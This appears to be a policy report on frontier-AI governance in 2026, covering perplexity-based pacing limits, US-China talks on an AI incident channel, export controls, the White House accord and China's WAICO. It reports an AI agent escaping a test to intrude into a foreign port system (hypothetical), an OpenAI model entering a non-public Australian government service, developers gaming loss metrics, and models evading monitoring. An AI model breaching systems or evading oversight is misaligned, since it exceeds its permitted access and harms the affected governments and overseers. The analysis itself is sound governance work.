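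OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of data from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses them for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The later rate is estimated from less than a year of models. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measured the loss may explain the curve's shape.

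Even so, the release gave outsiders a warning they would not otherwise have had. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. McCandlish's disclosure supports this view. Counting operations misses these efficiency gains, while perplexity captures those that improve pre-training.

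### Kaplan's reply

Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and a critique of the proposal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

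The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

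OpenAI's history supports this. Mowshowitz points out that the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all the progress of that period, including the first reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on perplexity could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. The effect could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into training that the cap didn't restrict.

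Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives that letter a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but detecting subtler tricks would require experts to read the developer's training code and data. It may also not always be clear what counts as cheating, since a company might have honest reasons for training its model to predict several tokens at a time.

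The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out a further problem in Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. Capabilities could jump when the limit ended or if somebody stole the unused methods.

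Kaplan's alternative is to track loss along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. The last three are closer to what worries governments but harder to measure than loss, which is a single number from a standard calculation. There is no agreed unit, for example, for the share of a research programme that AI carried out.

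Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still favour a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They see it as a first standard that the industry could improve, and would prefer that it also restrict better training methods. Their view seems too generous if the limit stood alone, given the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5. The case for publishing the numbers is much stronger, and neither company disputes it. Both have now published theirs, but the curves are not directly comparable because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. A low loss on OpenAI's code is weak evidence of a low loss on another company's web pages. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

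### What shared data give away

Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Rivals can also learn from the figures that a large improvement in pre-training is possible and roughly when OpenAI achieved it, which may encourage them to look for it. Other monitoring data could help attackers, who could use a register of data centres to choose targets or a detailed incident report to repeat an attack.

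Companies can limit the damage by disclosing less precise figures. McCandlish gave an upper bound for most models rather than a figure for each. That was enough to show that thresholds in two jurisdictions might miss them, and it revealed little about how Anthropic trains. Mowshowitz suggests that companies could begin with numbers that outsiders can compare only within one family of models. Outsiders could then see whether a company was speeding up, but could not rank it precisely against its competitors.

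Another option is to give different recipients different amounts of detail. A regulator might receive the full account of an incident, other developers a description of the flaw, and the public a summary once the affected companies had fixed it. Similarly, a trusted body could keep the text of the shared test set secret, run each company's model on it and release only the scores. This would also stop developers from training on the text. Companies would still need to trust that body with access to their unreleased models, and governments would need a way to check reports without exposing the secrets behind them.

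The OECD takes a simpler approach. It publishes every company report in full and tells organisations to leave out anything confidential. This protects secrets well, but the reports omit much of what a government would most want to know.

A testing scheme that informs only Washington does little to create the common facts on which the argument for sharing depends. The Trump administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of that material may well be sensitive, but other governments cannot rely on tests whose terms they have not seen.

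## The case for agreement between the United States and China first

The United States and China could warn each other about dangerous AI systems without waiting for a treaty, a UN agency or a shared test set. Supporters of a bilateral deal argue that even a one-page agreement could cover nearly all the companies developing the most advanced AI, because those companies are concentrated in the two countries. In 2025, the two countries had about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers. A declaration by a hundred other governments would cover hardly any of these companies.

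Two countries are also more likely to agree on precise terms. Delegates at a large summit usually settle on wording that everyone can accept, which would probably exclude a strict definition of a reportable incident.

An AI accident could also cause a conflict between the two countries. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into the control system of a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack. The American government would be best placed to tell them it was an accident, and a general declaration on AI safety would not help them decide whether to retaliate.

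Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that regulating frontier AI would require the United States and China to cooperate, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). He also warned that China should be prevented from becoming the dominant AI power. The two positions are compatible, but by holding both, Amodei is asking Beijing to accept limits on AI while wanting it to lose the competition.

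The American government can also currently deliver less than the argument implies. Federal tests of advanced models are voluntary, and California enforces its own law, as New York will from January 2027. A president who promised China that American developers would report every escape might therefore need Congress to require this. Chinese leaders face fewer legal obstacles at home, though their existing AI rules deal mostly with content.

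### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in California. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems. The Chinese delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, also protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The US government said afterwards that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China.

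No second round followed during Biden's term, probably in large part because of the agenda. The Americans regarded export controls on advanced chips as a matter of national security and did not want to bargain over them in a meeting about safety. The Chinese side saw the controls as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry, and thought the United States could not expect to discuss that industry's risks without discussing the controls too. The first meeting also ended without a joint statement, which left officials with little to build on.

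Biden and Xi did agree on one narrow point in Lima that November, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little change from either government. The United States had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and there was no public sign that China planned to let a computer order a launch. The statement doesn't prevent a president from ordering a strike after an AI system gives a false warning of incoming missiles, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems. Even so, it is the most specific limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing.

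### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The talks resumed under President Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed there to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

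Four months later the dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York in the third week of September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed AI. On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

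Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks gives them senior officials and a regular series of meetings, which the Geneva talks lacked. It also ties them to disputes about tariffs and soybeans. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might lose its meeting place, and each side would be tempted to use safety as a bargaining tool.

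Xi made a state visit to Washington later the same week, and both governments then published separate but very similar texts of what they had agreed. Both texts announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the White House and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese State Council.

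The texts also use different names for the technology, "artificial intelligence" in the Chinese one and "super intelligence", or SI, in the American one. SI is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI and does not mean superintelligence in MIRI's sense, so a headline saying that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence does not show that they discussed machines that could outwit humanity. The two names may also cause trouble if officials later have to decide whether a fairly ordinary model's failure is an "SI incident".

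CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the resulting working groups. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The AI channel may need those communications, because officials who discover an intrusion will want to know at once whether the other side's armed forces are behind it.

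### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically.

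Trump told NBC that he and Xi had gone further and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. The guardrails may therefore require nothing new. Trump could count the voluntary American tests as a guardrail, and Xi could count China's approval procedure for public chatbots. The phrase could equally cover a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons. Outsiders cannot tell which meaning, if any, the two leaders intended.

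Bessent described a second agreement the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would require human involvement even when a drone picks a single target, while the second might let the drone fire if a person had approved the operation as a whole.

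The account in Xiong mentions neither the guardrails nor military decisions. Governments choose what to put in these summaries, so the omission does not show that Trump and Bessent were wrong. But American officials would find it hard to hold China to a promise it has not acknowledged. Only three of the commitments that officials have described since 2024 appear in texts from both governments.

| Commitment | Who has stated it | Form |
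|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Published statements, November 2024 |
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments | Published texts, September 2026 |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Published texts, September 2026 |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent, as something he expected | Speech, November 2026 |
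| AI always under human control | Xi, as something the two countries should ensure | Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | Television interview, November 2026 |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent | Television interview, November 2026 |

It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent as saying on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. A week later the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. No public report of a separate session seems to have appeared by 5 December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the November exchange.

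Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up most of that meeting, because the two countries have yet to complete their planned tariff cuts or settle the future of the truce, according to AsiaOne.

### What the incident channel still needs

The agreement to have a channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. To work, the channel needs a threshold for reporting, named staff, a response time and a duty to act, but the governments have published almost nothing about these.

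| Requirement | What it would settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which incidents a government must report | The agreed texts say only "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; Bessent has spoken of serious ones |
| Named staff | Who sends and answers alerts, at any hour | Nothing |
| Response time | How soon the alert and the reply must come | Bessent expects quick warnings, but there is no deadline |
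| Duty to act | What each side must do after an alert | Nothing |

An incident in June shows why the threshold for sending an alert matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese, a test of harm done might not have required Washington to send an alert, but a test of unauthorised entry into a government system certainly would have. The second test seems better for this purpose, because a harmless intrusion can still look like espionage to the country that discovers it.

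Staffing is harder than it sounds. The person on duty must be able to reach both the developer's engineers and someone senior enough to stop a military response, and the person at the other end must answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call, even though the two countries already had a defence telephone link.

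The response time depends partly on domestic law. California allows developers up to 15 days for most incident reports, which go to the state, but an AI agent can copy itself or attack other systems in minutes. Unless developers also have to report quickly to the federal government, the United States could meet a strict deadline in its agreement with China and still send a warning days late, because it had learned of the incident late. China would need a similar duty for its own developers. The channel works poorly without national incident-reporting laws, which is a reason to pass them.

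The duty to act is the hardest part to negotiate. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* summarised by EconoTimes, points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. LaRoche argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

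Cold War precedent supports starting with an agreement between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and specified what to use it for in a short, separate agreement in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try immediately to make it harmless.

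A similar AI agreement could require the government where the developer is based to have the system shut down, preserve its records and explain what it was built to do. The government receiving the alert would hold off retaliating for a fixed number of hours while it investigated. Neither superpower could plausibly have passed off a deliberate nuclear strike as an accident, but a government that had sent an AI agent to spy on its rival could plausibly claim that the spying was accidental. The government receiving the alert would therefore want evidence to support the other's explanation.

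Governments also have reasons not to send alerts. Sending one means admitting a failure, may expose the developer to lawsuits, and could reveal an unreleased model that the rival did not know about. Officials would probably send more alerts if, under the agreement, an alert did not count as an admission of fault. Even then, they might not report an incident at a secret military laboratory.

### Chips as a bargaining matter

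The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which has long wanted the restrictions lifted. This gives the United States something to offer in return for promises about safety. It also means that a decision about chips can disrupt talks on other subjects.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China that Chinese companies rent remotely, AsiaOne reports. The meeting still went ahead in good spirits, so new controls do not always stop the two presidents from talking. However, analysts thought the measures would test the limits of the détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

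It is unclear how much China would concede in return for chips. The best model that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said on 20 November that they had ordered few of them while China builds its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right on both counts, Beijing is accepting weaker hardware now to depend less on the United States later, and an offer of more H200s would not tempt it much. The newest chips might, but Washington would be most reluctant to offer those. Bessent had said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), and he describes an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

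American experts disagree about how to use this leverage, or whether to use it at all. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hold back even those (EconoTimes). For instance, the two governments might compare ways of keeping an AI agent inside its test environment without revealing how they trained it or bringing chips into the discussion.

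Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, favour narrow talks combined with pressure through export controls. The controls might keep China interested in talking, and they slow Chinese developers in the meantime. However, they work as a bargaining tool only if the United States would relax them in return for something, and American officials have not said what they would want. The Geneva meeting also showed that China can use talks on safety to complain about the pressure.

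The Carnegie Endowment has published the case against trading chips for safety promises. The strongest reason for this view is that Beijing could quickly abandon a promise, but the chips would keep working for years. Ten thousand H200s, whose peak speed is about the same as the H100's, could perform a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations every twelve weeks. Washington would also have no reliable way to tell whether China was keeping its promise.

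Comparing testing methods or staffing a hotline does not require easing export controls, so Chan's proposal is compatible with either of the others. The positions differ mainly over what should happen afterwards, when one side asks for a major concession. The objection to trading chips for promises is persuasive, but it would be weaker against trading them for something inspectors could see, such as access to a data centre. For now, modest steps have the stronger record, because the dialogue and the incident channel are the only new measures that both governments have accepted in writing since 2024.

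### How the talks look from China

China's official position is more favourable to talks than that of the United States. Xi said in Washington that the two countries compete in AI but have "even more reasons to cooperate", according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). A few days later a government spokesperson repeated that China was willing to continue the dialogue (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump, by contrast, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. However, a country that is behind gives up less by being willing to talk, since any slowdown by the leader helps it to catch up.

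Many Chinese commentators distrust American warnings about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's September call for slower development as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. Trump called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Each side suspected that warnings of catastrophe were meant to help the other, and such suspicion makes it harder to agree on limits. The rhetoric had softened by the time Xi arrived in Washington.

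Chinese specialists who work on AI risk tend to blame the political relationship for poor cooperation. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that relations were deteriorating just as the science was advancing, and that this was damaging cooperation on the risks. On this view, export controls are part of the safety problem because they convince Chinese officials that the United States wants to contain China. American supporters of the controls would reply that they restrain a competitor that might build dangerous systems. Both could be right, so it would be better to leave export controls out of a first agreement.

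The practical approach also has some support in China. The state-owned China Daily covered a Brookings discussion in October under the title *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Exchanges between specialists could produce a draft threshold for the incident channel that officials on both sides might adopt, but these exchanges will not settle the dispute over chips.

### The countries left out

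A deal between two governments leaves out more than 190 others whose people face the same risks. In the June incident, for example, an American company's model had entered an Australian system. The channel agreed in September would have given Australia no warning, because it connects only Washington and Beijing. The two powers might also choose thresholds that suit their own companies and present them as the international standard. And they could agree to protect each other's infrastructure from AI agents while doing nothing to protect hospitals in smaller countries.

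One reply is that other countries can join later or copy the arrangement. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Sedensky that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". The history of arms control gives this some support. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and opened it to other states, and more than a hundred joined. Including them all from the start might have taken years, and the tests would have kept spreading fallout over countries that were not in the three-power talks.

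This reply is strong for an incident channel. Other countries lose nothing when the United States and China avoid a war over a misunderstanding, and the two governments could easily add a promise to warn any third country that an incident affects. The reply is much weaker for rules about who may build advanced AI. If the two countries wrote a limit by themselves, it could preserve their lead, as many states without nuclear weapons believe the Non-Proliferation Treaty has done for the nuclear powers. Governments that had no part in writing the limit would have less reason to obey it, and the United States and China would need their help if developers moved abroad.

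## What the American and Chinese governments accept in wider forums

Most governments other than those of the United States and China would rather settle the rules for AI in forums that include them, such as the UN, the G20 or the AI summits. China usually endorses what other governments draft there. Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has often refused to do so, on the grounds that AI is a matter for national governments and the companies that build it.

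### The American case against global rules

The American government's first objection concerns who has the right to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. When the General Assembly voted on the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate", according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

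Accountability is a serious concern in the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 members has one vote and very few have a frontier AI developer. The others could call for limits that would mostly burden Americans, and American voters could not remove the people responsible.

American officials also fear losing their lead. Vice-President JD Vance warned the Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". David Sacks, who was Trump's AI "czar" until March 2026 and still advises the president, put the lead over China at six to nine months and said the United States could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If Sacks is right, an international body that took a year to approve each new model could erase that lead.

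The administration also thinks companies are better placed than officials to keep models safe. Sacks has said safety is up to developers and public fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Where the government does regulate, Kratsios prefers to do so sector by sector, the government technology publication MeriTalk reported from the India summit in February 2026. Under this approach, a medical regulator would judge an AI system that reads X-rays, and no single authority would judge the model behind it.

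The objection to the UN panel is the least persuasive of these, because the panel has no power to regulate. The argument about the American lead is stronger, but it applies mainly to rules that bind only American companies, since a limit that held back Chinese developers equally would leave the gap much as it was. The main worry must therefore be that China would not comply. A White House memorandum this spring accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Officials who believe this will not readily accept a Chinese promise they cannot check.

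The administration does not object to every kind of global norm. Fudan University's commentary quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as wanting to put American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Countries that adopted American models would also adopt some American rules, without negotiating over either.

### What Trump said in Shenzhen

Trump restated the policy to Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, but news reports differ on whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) and Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ*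 (2026) say he opposed "globalist" regulation.

Whether the president opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation matters more for Congress than for a treaty, because both versions of his remark rule out a global regulator. He could still sign a strict American law if he opposes only "globalist" regulation, but presumably would not if he opposes "robust" regulation. Both versions also include his warning that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, though he did not propose an international way to manage them.

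### The agreement that companies signed in September

The administration's answer to those bad elements is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, lists the six companies behind it as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump and the companies' leaders signed it in person.

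Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the text. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
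2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

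The third layer's use of an auditor is more demanding than the EU's AI Act, which lets providers evaluate their own models. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as designed. The reports go to the company's own board, with no duty to show them to a government or the public. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

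The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also expected the companies to be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding a scandal that would bring regulation on all of them.

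Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". According to the signed text itself, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

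That clause is probably the most useful part of the document. A company that has called these controls critical to a safe future will find it awkward to lobby against a law requiring them. But for now, Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. Duball writes that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had helped make a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete. This supports the administration's complaint that legislation is slow, but a law that required outside audits without prescribing the tests would not become outdated so quickly.

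The accord places no legal or moral obligation on anyone outside the United States, and Trump has shown little interest in extending it to China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared on 2 October, about a week after Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### China's programme

China presents itself as the defender of countries that others leave out. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and gives the UN the central role in governing it. It also opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, a clear reference to American export controls on chips.

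The argument from equal sovereignty is that no government should have to adopt another's political values to get access to a technology that everybody will need. The G7 wrote its code of conduct without China, India or any African country, and 118 countries took part in none of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined. A country with no large data centre gains little from a rule about frontier training runs and more from cheap models, trained engineers and a vote on technical standards.

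This position has wide support. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Four months earlier it had adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the Biden administration had drafted, also without a vote. American hostility to UN work on AI is therefore recent and could change with another president.

China has since founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

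The organisation's founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, such as Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). These countries make up at least 28 of the 29 founders, so the organisation has almost no members in western Europe or North America. China is the only founder with leading frontier AI developers.

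WAICO's powers appear modest. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no authority to inspect developers, set binding rules or settle disputes. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, so the July signatures alone do not show that WAICO has begun work or can bind its members.

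The new body, WAICO, also fits awkwardly with China's view that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. It is not a UN agency, although Guterres attended the signing and the agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter. A country that wants help with AI could soon have to choose between a UN fund that does not yet exist and WAICO, which is based in Shanghai and over which China would have considerable influence.

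Giving poorer countries access also benefits Chinese business. According to a Fudan University commentary, when developers abroad build on open Chinese models, Chinese software tools and cloud services may spread with them. This strategy is much like Bessent's, but with lower prices. The offer still has value, because a clinic in Laos benefits from a free model whatever the motive for publishing it.

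The programme's greater weakness is that it requires little of Chinese developers. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, but has not said what a company must do to ensure this or who would check that it complies. A strict reading of equal sovereignty makes checking harder, because any government could refuse foreign inspectors on principle.

### The record since 2023

A government's decisions about what to join are a slightly better guide to its policy than its statements. The table compares the two governments' decisions on seven international texts and votes.

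| Forum | United States | China | What joining involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | A statement of shared concern, with no legal duties |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Endorsed | Non-binding principles on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Non-binding text that favours voluntary measures led by industry |
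| UN vote on the scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | In favour | Approving 40 experts with no power over developers |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Binding duties, but only after ratification and entry into force |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not a signer | Not a signer | Voluntary promises on testing and incident alerts |
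| Decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Did not block it | Did not block it | Two years of drafting, with legal force undecided |

China could not have signed the Council of Europe's convention, because until it enters into force, only the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft it may sign, and China was not one of them. The weapons decision came from a UN arms conference in Geneva that works by consensus, so neither government can have formally objected. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, reports that the United States had proposed a slower, five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

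The American record changed with the presidency. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley declaration and signed the convention. Of the five decisions since Trump's return, the United States has accepted two and China four. The UN vote was the most lopsided, at 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews.

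Neither of the two decisions that the Trump administration accepted exposed the United States to rules it opposed. The New Delhi text matched the administration's preference for voluntary measures, and the Geneva conference cannot adopt rules over an American objection. In the General Assembly, the United States can lose a vote, and did. But having a veto cannot fully explain the administration's choices, because it also refused the Paris statement, which bound nobody. Britain refused that statement too, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. A government can therefore refuse a declaration because it wants more from it, though this was plainly not Vance's complaint.

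China's better attendance is weak evidence that it would accept real constraints. Its vote for the scientific panel, for example, required almost nothing of it. The United States does more in the more demanding kinds of participation, since it is represented in both the OECD's reporting scheme and the network of government testing institutes, and China is in neither. The United States is thus more hostile than China to global governance in its speeches and votes, but more open in some of the practical work. This is again partly a matter of who was invited, because the G7 and its partners built both of those arrangements.

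Neither government has ratified a binding international agreement made specifically for AI, which is the firmest conclusion the table supports. Almost no other country has ratified one either.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Other governments have responded by offering less demanding terms. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

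OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the French document. Google and Meta signed only the American one and Microsoft signed only the French one, so whether a company makes one voluntary promise is evidently a poor guide to whether it will make another.

Critics say the Call is too weak to hold signatories to their commitments. It has no deadlines, so nobody can say that a signatory is late. It also sets no common risk limits, so two companies could find the same dangerous ability in their models, make opposite decisions, and both still comply. The phrase "where appropriate" further weakens the promise of outside testing because it apparently lets each signatory judge when testing is needed.

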